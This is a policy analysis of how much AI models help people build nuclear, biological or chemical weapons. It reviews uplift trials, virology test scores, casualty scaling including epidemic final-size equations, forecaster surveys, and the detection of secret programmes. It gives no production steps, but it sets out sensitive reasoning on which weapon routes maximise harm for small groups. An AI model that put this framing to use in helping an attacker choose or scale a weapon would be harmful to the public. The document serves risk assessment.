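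The table summarises what the study found for each stage of a weapons programme.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Useful for simulation and design if good data exist | The most useful stage for AI | Strong agreement that AI can predict toxicity and help design molecules |
| Acquisition | Some help with supply chains, but AI cannot supply fissile material | Helps people identify what they need | One of the most useful stages for AI |
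| Production | More efficient manufacturing, mainly of non-nuclear parts | Disputed | Better process control, but handling toxic chemicals stays dangerous |
| Weaponisation | Better simulations and non-nuclear components | Little help | Some help with devices, but expertise still essential |
| Delivery | Better guidance and targeting | Help with planning, but conditions are unpredictable | Help with planning |

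I mark biological production as disputed because the study's findings differ. Survey respondents thought AI and automation could greatly help scale up production, especially for well-resourced groups, but the later trend analysis projected only a limited effect.

Respondents thought AI might help a nuclear weapons programme optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, but they expected the complexity of the work and a shortage of data to limit that help. This forecast is the closest the public evidence comes to addressing the production of fissile material.

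The survey's overall conclusion was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Respondents thought the most immediate dangers, for every kind of weapon, were disinformation and help with planning operations, neither of which makes the weapon itself easier to build.

The team chose people who advise governments because it found much of the literature speculative. That is reasonable where data are scarce, but these advisers may share assumptions, and they answered before any of the 2026 models existed.

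### Biology: the early planning trials

Biological trials began with planning exercises. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. In their review of earlier trials, Gupta and colleagues report that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild improvement, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results are now out of date, as RAND's models were from the summer of 2023 and far more capable ones have replaced them.

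Results began to change in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, includes a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and participants with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 and released the model with stricter safeguards.

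However, each condition had only eight to ten people, and the results did not include a test of statistical significance. A ratio can also mislead when the starting score is low, because a plan can improve greatly in relative terms and still be certain to fail.

### Virology tests

Models' scores on written tests have risen much more clearly. The result for OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, some of which involve images. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

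The experts averaged 22% on the test. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores have since levelled off. Anthropic later reported 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 59% for the earlier Mythos 5, and it does not regard such small differences as meaningful.

As with the tests of tacit knowledge, high scores do not show that a beginner could put the answers to use.

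### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety classifiers switched off.

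AI access did not improve the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In the later tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

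The participants' chat records suggest that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

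The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped pay for the trial, so the trial's independence from the Forum matters. The Forum could advise on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. An outside board of biosafety and security experts reviewed the findings before publication. The Forum had announced this review in *Latest from the FMF* when it described the grant.

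A bigger problem is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range is consistent with no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

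This gives a rough check on the previous section's example, which assumed that AI increased biological knowledge fivefold. For the three core tasks together, the researchers' best estimate was a 1.32-fold increase. Using that figure cuts the biological gain from 0.04 to about 0.003, which is still roughly ten times the nuclear gain. The comparison remains shaky because it assumes that AI doubles nuclear knowledge, an effect for which nobody has published a measurement.

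Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before anyone knew the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) said 16%. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey of specialists, including Bajema and Zarka's.

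After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them for an estimate if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, and the median answer was 0.7%.

Other laboratory trials have been too small to be conclusive. Gupta and colleagues list one with ten participants, which leaned in favour of AI, and one with eight, which found no evidence of uplift. They also list a trial of computer-based tasks in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate. The contrast with Active Site's results suggests that AI currently helps beginners much more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

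The Active Site trial is good evidence of low uplift for beginners who used mid-2025 models, but not evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to find for itself.

### Trained biologists and newer models

Newer trials have tested people with doctorates instead of beginners. For its April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

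The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. No participant produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview on its own averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the participants who used it.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Specialists in the field, however, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so Anthropic described the model as a force multiplier for people's existing skills.

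Later tests suggest more strongly that AI can replace some specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

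Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the task was defensive. The specialists also caught technical problems that the model had missed. Other testers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and users who did not know how to challenge the model tended to keep its errors in their work.

This pattern fits Bajema and Zarka's prediction that AI would help skilled people most. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

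### Chemistry: a famous demonstration and few trials

The best-known chemical result dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Researchers at a small American drug-discovery company ran the altered toxicity program mentioned earlier, and in under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included VX, a nerve agent already known for decades. The demonstration showed that a specialised tool can propose dangerous molecules quickly, but the researchers made none of them and did not test whether anyone could make, store or use them.

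Newer chemical evaluations are few and small. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on two experts in defence against chemical weapons, whose views resembled those of the biologists. For Mythos 5.1, three such experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0, meaning nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. With so few raters and such different scores, the result mostly shows that the ratings depend heavily on the rater.

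The experiment by Gupta and colleagues remains the largest chemical test. It found no material uplift, even though graders rated the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level. This is plausibly because the control group could find a lot of chemistry online, so expert-level instruction from a model may not have added much. The usual ranking of chemical weapons between nuclear and biological ones is therefore based more on arguments about materials and spread than on measurements of how much AI helps.

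### Why there is so little public evidence on nuclear weapons

Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, none of which focused on nuclear weapons. Nine dealt only or mainly with biology, and one covered all four domains together. Anthropic's published weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 cover only chemical and biological risks.

Secrecy explains much of the difference. Evaluators need to know the right answers to test a model's advice on nuclear weapon design, and governments classify many of them. Biologists can draw on open scientific literature and practise on a harmless virus, as Active Site's participants did. There is no equally convenient public exercise for producing fissile material or assembling a warhead.

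If officials published the results, they would also confirm which of a model's answers to design questions were correct. Governments therefore have good reason to test in private, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration has done with Anthropic's models. Anthropic does not publish the findings.

Outsiders cannot infer much from this silence. Secret tests may have shown that models are useless for weapon design, or they may have shown something alarming, and officials could have reason to withhold either result. Bajema and Zarka give one reason to expect limited help: the basic science is public, but the critical design details are classified, so a commercial model should have had little chance to learn them. This inference about training data is sensible, but nobody outside government can check it against a model's performance.

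Some public evidence suggests that AI gives little uplift to non-experts planning to smuggle nuclear material. For weapon design and for engineers in a state enrichment programme, there are expert opinions but no published trials. The lack of trials is not evidence of either low uplift or hidden danger.

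## Casualties from explosions, poisons and self-replicating agents

The expected harm from a weapon is the chance that a group completes it multiplied by the number of people it could kill, which differs enormously between weapons. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths. The common view is that a small group could kill the most people with a contagious biological agent, because of how each weapon's harm grows as its maker puts more resources into it.

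### Explosions

An explosion's energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance, but the area it destroys on the ground grows only with the square. Analysts therefore compare nuclear weapons by their equivalent megatonnage (EMT), which Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* defines as:

EMT = Y^(2/3)

The area destroyed by a nuclear blast grows roughly as Y^(2/3), where Y is the yield in megatons and one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. A bomb with eight times the yield therefore destroys about four times the area (8^(2/3) = 4), while eight bombs of the original size would destroy eight times the area if they hit different places. The rule fits blast better than fire. Clear air absorbs little of the heat, so the burned area may grow almost in proportion to the yield.

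If AI helped a new nuclear state design higher-yield weapons, the destroyed area would grow more slowly than the yield. Extra bombs therefore usually do more harm than bigger bombs, but each one needs its own fissile material. At the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg of plutonium per bomb, ten bombs would take about 80 kg. The shortage of material that makes a first bomb unlikely also keeps a new arsenal small.

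Deaths seem to grow even more slowly than the area destroyed. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the ways humanity could die out, cites estimates by Xia and colleagues, who modelled several nuclear wars. In their scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons kill 52 million people directly, while 250 of 100 kilotons kill 127 million. The yield rises 6.7-fold and the two-thirds rule predicts a 3.5-fold rise in area, but deaths rise only 2.4-fold, probably because the extra area is less crowded. Additional weapons also kill fewer people each, for a similar reason. In the smallest scenario, 100 weapons kill 27 million people, about 270,000 each. When the United States and its allies fight Russia, 4,400 much larger weapons kill 360 million, about 82,000 each.

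### Poisons and agents that do not spread

A chemical weapon harms only people who breathe in or touch the agent, so the amount released and the number of people within reach both limit casualties. As a rough rule, doubling the amount released at most doubles the number of people harmed, and once the agent has reached everyone in a building, releasing more adds little harm.

Better technical advice can't make a poison kill more people than are exposed to it. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous weapons, argues that technical help would have made the Aum Shinrikyo cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That may be true of its biological weapons, which failed completely. The cult's sarin was impure, and a purer batch would have killed more people on the Tokyo subway, but only among those exposed to it.

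Most of the biological agents that states have turned into weapons also harm only people who come into contact with the material the attacker released. Anthrax, which the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk produced, does not normally pass from one person to another, and neither do toxins such as ricin. Such agents are still far more potent by weight than chemical agents, so an anthrax attack could kill a great many people, but the attacker would have to make and deliver all the material that killed them.

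### Agents that spread

People infected with a contagious agent spread it to others. Epidemiologists measure this spread with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is still susceptible. If R0 is below 1, each case produces less than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak can grow until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it.

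Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, derives the share of a population that such an outbreak eventually infects. In the standard model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered and immune, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If z is the share ever infected, then:

1 - z = exp(-R0 z)

The share of people who escape infection, on the left side, must equal the probability on the right side that one person escapes, given how many others were infected and how contagious each of them was.

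For R0 = 2, setting z = 0.80 gives 0.20 on the left and exp(-1.6), or about 0.20, on the right, so an unchecked outbreak would infect about 80% of the population. The share infected is 58% for R0 = 1.5 and 31% for R0 = 1.2. The number of deaths is z times the size of the population times the share of infected people who die. In a country of 10 million, a disease with R0 = 2 that killed 1% of the people it infected would cause about 80,000 deaths.

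The equation does not include the amount of agent released. As *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) points out, R0 alone determines the share of people who escape infection. The attacker's resources matter mainly at the beginning, when an outbreak can die out by luck. In one common version of Britton's model, the probability of this is 1/R0 raised to the power of the number of people infected at the start. With R0 = 2, an outbreak has a 50% chance of dying out if it begins with one case and less than a 0.1% chance if it begins with ten.

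Britton simulated 10,000 outbreaks with R0 = 1.5 in a community of 1,000 people, each starting from a single case. About two-thirds died out early. Nearly all the others infected between 480 and 680 people, close to the 583 that the equation predicts.

Once an outbreak takes hold, the size of the initial release has almost no effect on how many people are eventually infected. With R0 = 2, an attacker who infected 1% of a city at the outset, or 100,000 people in a city of 10 million, would raise the share eventually infected from 79.7% to 80.0%. A small group with the right pathogen could therefore in principle do as much harm as a state with the same one, which is not true of bombs, nerve agents or anthrax. Because the maximum harm depends on the pathogen, the most important question about AI is whether it helps people obtain or design a dangerous one.

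The most extreme biological proposal is mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, biologists worry that immune systems, which recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, might not detect mirror bacteria, and that the viruses that prey on bacteria could not attack them. Such bacteria might infect plants and animals as well as people and bring down food supplies, in which case a model of person-to-person spread would understate the damage. In 2024 a group of scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria. They described the work as hard, expensive and slow. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that AI systems with superhuman research skills could make it possible for more people.

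### How the ceilings compare

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki provide direct evidence for the lowest nuclear ceiling. Estimates of deaths at Hiroshima by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000. A terrorist group's crude device might be weaker or fail, though a modern city centre can be more crowded than Hiroshima was. The table combines this history with Xia and colleagues' scenarios and the final-size equation. The second and last rows are simple arithmetic to show scale, not forecasts.

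| Event | Possible deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One crude nuclear device in a city | Up to about 100,000 to 300,000 | Hiroshima, and the 270,000 deaths per weapon in the smallest war scenario |
| Ten weapons used on cities by a new nuclear state | About 2.7 million | The same average, multiplied by ten |
| Regional war with 100 to 500 weapons | 27 to 164 million directly, and 255 million to 2.5 billion from famine | Xia and colleagues, India and Pakistan |
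| War between large arsenals with 4,400 weapons | 360 million directly, and over 5 billion from famine | Xia and colleagues, United States and its allies against Russia |
| Severe engineered pandemic | 64 million if 1% of infected people die, 640 million if 10% die | R0 = 2 among 8 billion people, with no countermeasures |

The maximum death toll of a pandemic is hundreds or thousands of times higher than that of a single nuclear device, and in that sense the common view is right. A war between countries with large nuclear arsenals could kill more people than either, but it would not require further proliferation. An event made possible by AI-assisted proliferation would fall in the first or second row, unless a new nuclear state drew the larger powers into a war.

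### The dispute over nuclear winter

Most of the deaths in the largest nuclear war scenarios come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground, and harvests would fail far from the fighting.

Scientists disagree about how much soot would get that high. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia and colleagues with Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that the two sides have mostly split by employer since the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because severe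 cooling would make a first strike self-defeating. Nuclear winter researchers also face suspicion, because many have campaigned for arms control.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, ran no models and gave no death toll. It traced the effects of explosions through fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step. It also proposed more realistic scenarios for future research, the largest of which uses 2,000 warheads. Xia and colleagues' largest scenario uses 4,400, more than all nine nuclear states together had deployed at the start of 2026. Their figure of 5 billion deaths is therefore better read as an extreme case than as a central estimate.

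Their famine figures also assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only in limited ways. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, studies that assume continued trade and rapid, large-scale adaptation find that people could prevent many of these deaths, perhaps even all. Climate models can't predict whether governments would keep exporting food during such a crisis, because that depends on politics.

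Smaller wars could still have global effects. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulated regional war that cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C on average in its first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The effects lasted about six years. That 1°C average falls within even the sceptical forecast in *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, which gives a 90% confidence range of 0.004°C to 4°C for global cooling after the next large nuclear conflict. *A non-alarmist model* converts this into an average of 75,000 deaths a year, counting the years without a war, compared with the tens of millions a year that more alarming assumptions would imply. The several-hundredfold difference between these figures shows how little anyone knows about the upper end of nuclear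 harm. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

### Doubts about an engineered pandemic

SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* concludes from the 1945 bombings that one nuclear bomb can destroy a city in seconds, and typical strategic warheads have at least ten times the yield of those bombs. No comparable evidence exists for a deliberate pandemic. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, notes that no suspected bioweapon attack has killed 100,000 people. The 1918 influenza shows that a natural pathogen can kill tens of millions, but not that people could design one as deadly and contagious, and the forecasters whose arguments Williams summarises disagreed about how hard that would be.

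Many of those forecasters also doubted that anyone would want such a weapon. Nobody can aim a contagious agent, so it may spread back to the country or group that released it. That risk should deter most states and any group with a population to protect. It would not deter someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately, and some forecasters thought a state without nuclear weapons might want the agent as a deterrent, or might try to immunise its own people first. The objection is a reason to lower the estimated probability of an attack, but not the estimated number of deaths if one happens.

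Countermeasures lower that number, and the final-size equation can be used to calculate by how much. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) extends the equation to a population in which a share v is already immune. A major outbreak becomes impossible if R0(1 - v) is 1 or less. With R0 = 2, immunity in a quarter of the population would cut the share infected from 80% to about 44%, and immunity in half of it would prevent a major outbreak. People who stay at home or wear masks infect fewer others, and treatment reduces the share of patients who die.

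Even if nobody responds to the outbreak, the equation probably overstates infections because it treats everyone as equally susceptible. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the outbreak is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. When susceptibility varies, the most susceptible people tend to catch the disease early, leaving people who are harder to infect.

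AI could also strengthen biodefence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to help spot unusual patterns of disease and speed up the design of treatments and vaccines. But a vaccine that arrives after most infections saves few lives, so these tools would have to shorten the whole response, including manufacturing and distribution. After a nuclear explosion, by contrast, only rescue, medical care and shelter from fallout can reduce casualties.

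### What forecasters expect

Forecasting surveys offer another way to compare the ceilings because they cover the likelihood of each disaster as well as its size. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, known as the XPT, in which 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in each field, estimated the likelihood of catastrophes. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The table combines the median answers in Williams's account with those in the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

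| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an engineered biological one. The nuclear forecasts are mostly about existing arsenals, so this contradicts the common view less than it seems to. Some forecasters ruled out terrorism as a cause because they thought no terrorist group could acquire the hundreds of weapons needed to kill a tenth of humanity. But the specialists thought engineered pathogens were more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

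These forecasts are weak evidence, partly because only 7 biorisk specialists answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction, compared with 13 nuclear specialists. The organisers had also recruited partly from people who study threats to humanity's survival. The biorisk specialists' answers are hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that no bioweapon attack would kill 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 3% chance to an engineered pathogen killing hundreds of millions by 2100. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of routes the survey didn't ask about, or may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ones. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT was released.

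More recent surveys use lower thresholds. PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* reports a 2024 study in which the median nuclear expert put the chance of a nuclear event killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For biology, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising fivefold to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. Over twenty years, those rates imply risks of about 6% and 26%. They can't be compared directly with the nuclear figures because the biological threshold is a hundred times lower, but the biological survey is one of the few to ask how much AI itself changes the risk.

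### What the ceilings add to expected harm

A high ceiling on deaths adds little to expected harm if the chance of reaching it is correspondingly small. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates both probability and harm for one case, a lone attacker who starts an epidemic. In its scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. GovAI estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the rise in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That is far below the pandemic ceiling in the earlier table, so the result does not depend on the worst case.

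If a terrorist's nuclear device killed 200,000 people, AI would have to raise the yearly chance of such an explosion by six percentage points to cause the same 12,000 expected deaths. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 4% chance that any nuclear weapon, from any source, would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. The difference in maximum death tolls therefore strongly supports ranking AI-assisted bioterrorism above AI-assisted nuclear terrorism.

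The case is weaker for new nuclear states. If such a state used ten weapons on cities and killed 2.7 million people, a rise of 0.44 percentage points in the yearly chance of that attack would match GovAI's figure. If the war grew to 100 weapons and 27 million deaths, a rise of 0.04 points would be enough, even without counting famine deaths. A latent state that built its weapons sooner because of AI might never use them, but increases this small are hard to rule out.

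GovAI also assumes a larger effect from AI than the evidence so far supports. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without it, although the trial used models from 2025. If AI's effect were a tenth of what GovAI assumes, it would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. One additional ten-weapon attack every 2,250 years would then cause as many deaths on average.

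## How easily a secret programme or an attacker is found

Expected harm also depends on how other countries respond. If they discover a weapons programme early, they can stop it with sanctions, diplomacy or force. If they can prove who carried out an attack, the threat of retaliation may deter it. Nuclear programmes seem easier to discover than biological ones, and nuclear attacks easier to trace. This is part of the case for ranking nuclear risk lower, though the historical record only partly supports it.

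### What each kind of programme leaves to find

In a 1993 study, the Office of Technology Assessment found that producing nuclear material leaves many observable traces, which analysts call signatures, and that this stage offers the best chance of catching a secret nuclear programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also helps, because it bars members other than the recognised nuclear powers from processing nuclear material without international inspection, except for a few military uses such as submarine propulsion. An undeclared plant is therefore strong evidence of a weapons programme.

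Plutonium is easier to detect than enriched uranium, according to the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp in MIT News' *Explained*. The reactors that produce it give off heat, which infrared satellites can look for, and leak small amounts of radioactive gas. An enrichment plant gives off a distinctive dust only when gas escapes, which seldom happens. Kemp hoped to develop cheap detectors sensitive enough to find that dust.

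Progress on such sensors has been slow. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that environmental monitoring could significantly improve the chances of finding undeclared nuclear sites. But *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reported that nobody had yet deployed a robust system. It attributed this to high costs, technical limits and the ease of taking countermeasures.

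Gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that many countries use to enrich uranium, make a secret nuclear programme harder to find. Research on centrifuge development in twenty countries, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help and that a secret programme would be enormously difficult to detect. A modest centrifuge plant does not need a vast industrial site like those of the Manhattan Project.

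Once a state has fissile material, building the weapon leaves few signs. Kemp says people could assemble one in an office building or even a big kitchen, and Allison and Herzog agree that small or scattered laboratories would be enough. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the production of fissile material. Anyone who stole or bought the material would skip the stage that is easiest to detect.

Chemical plants are much harder to judge from outside. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that there were hundreds of times more civilian chemical plants than nuclear facilities. Many use the same equipment and ingredients as a weapons plant, and some could switch to making nerve agents within weeks or months. A sample of a chemical warfare agent would be clear evidence, because these agents have almost no civilian use, but inspectors would need extensive access to the plant to get one.

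Biological programmes have the weakest signatures. The Office found nothing that clearly distinguished developing a biological weapon from defensive vaccine research, which uses the same knowledge and laboratory techniques. A programme could work in a small building and grow its agent shortly before use, so it would not need a large stockpile. The Office thought that weaponisation, including field tests and the preparation of spraying equipment, would probably be easier to detect than production. In nuclear programmes, production is easier to detect than weaponisation. But a group planning a single crude biological release could skip field tests.

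### Nuclear programmes in Iraq and Syria

Iraq's secret nuclear programme was enormous, yet outsiders missed much of it until 1991. Davis and Kay served on the inspection teams that entered Iraq after the Gulf War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), they estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and was worth $5 billion to $10 billion. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya near Baghdad, had its own 175-megawatt electricity substation. At full design capacity, the plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

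Analysts missed the signatures of Iraq's nuclear programme because they were looking for different ones. Iraq had chosen electromagnetic separation, a Manhattan Project method that most experts considered unpromising. During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They realised its importance only after an American aircraft hit it and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment.

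IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research site where Iraq developed the method, but they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The agency could call for a special inspection but had never done so, and no government had given it evidence to justify one. The IAEA recalls years of press speculation about secret work in Iraq but no hard information.

After the Gulf War, an electrical engineer who had worked on Iraq's nuclear project defected and helped inspectors understand what they were seeing. In June 1991 guards refused to let inspectors into a site, and the inspectors photographed about 100 trucks driving away from it. Under pressure from the United Nations, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

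This was an extreme case, because Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections that no other country faced, but it exposed a general weakness. More than a decade later, the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared sites with high confidence, but warned that countries might have undeclared weapons or material.

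Israel found and destroyed Syria's secret reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, before Syria had a weapon. A reactor is one of the more visible routes to a bomb, but it gives off heat and radioactive gases only once it is running. Finding one under construction therefore requires other evidence, such as photographs or informants' reports.

Allison and Herzog list four secret nuclear efforts that came to light from 1991 onwards, in Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The list cannot show what share of secret programmes other countries find, because nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden.

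### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for about two decades, although an accident at one of its sites killed dozens of people. In 1971 a top-secret order created the research organisation Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons the following year. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the government classified the biological programme even more highly than its nuclear one because the treaty made the biological programme illegal.

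In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how long it took to prove the cause. Rumours reached an émigré newspaper in West Germany within months. American analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the compound. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region.

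The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He doubted the American explanation, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet one. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the American explanation was correct. Meselson then led a team to the city and found that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. His final results appeared in 1994, fifteen years after the accident.

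Even that did not settle what the compound had been doing. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. American intelligence analysts thought pounds of anthrax must have escaped.

Outsiders learned how big the Soviet programme was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Hoffman reports that British and American experts first visited the laboratories in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before, but Soviet leaders continued to deny the programme.

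A country that gives up biological weapons can't easily prove that it has done so. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and began turning the laboratories over to cancer research. Zilinskas recounts that a Soviet delegation visited them in 1972 and that its leader complained of being shown too little. Former Soviet scientists recalled officials telling them in security briefings that the American work was continuing, so the Soviet Union had to do the same.

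AI could make a nuclear programme harder to detect by reducing the number of people who might defect or talk. Insiders were important in both the Iraqi and Soviet cases, and Kemp notes that a nuclear programme needs many people, which gives traditional intelligence a chance of finding it. Allison and Herzog forecast that AI will replace some specialists. A small biological team would have few potential informants even without AI.

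### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of how AI might affect the detection of secret nuclear programmes. They give states' ability to hide a programme a score, P(t), and other countries' ability to find it another score, D(t), where t is the number of years after 2025. What matters is the gap between them:

gap = P(t) - D(t)

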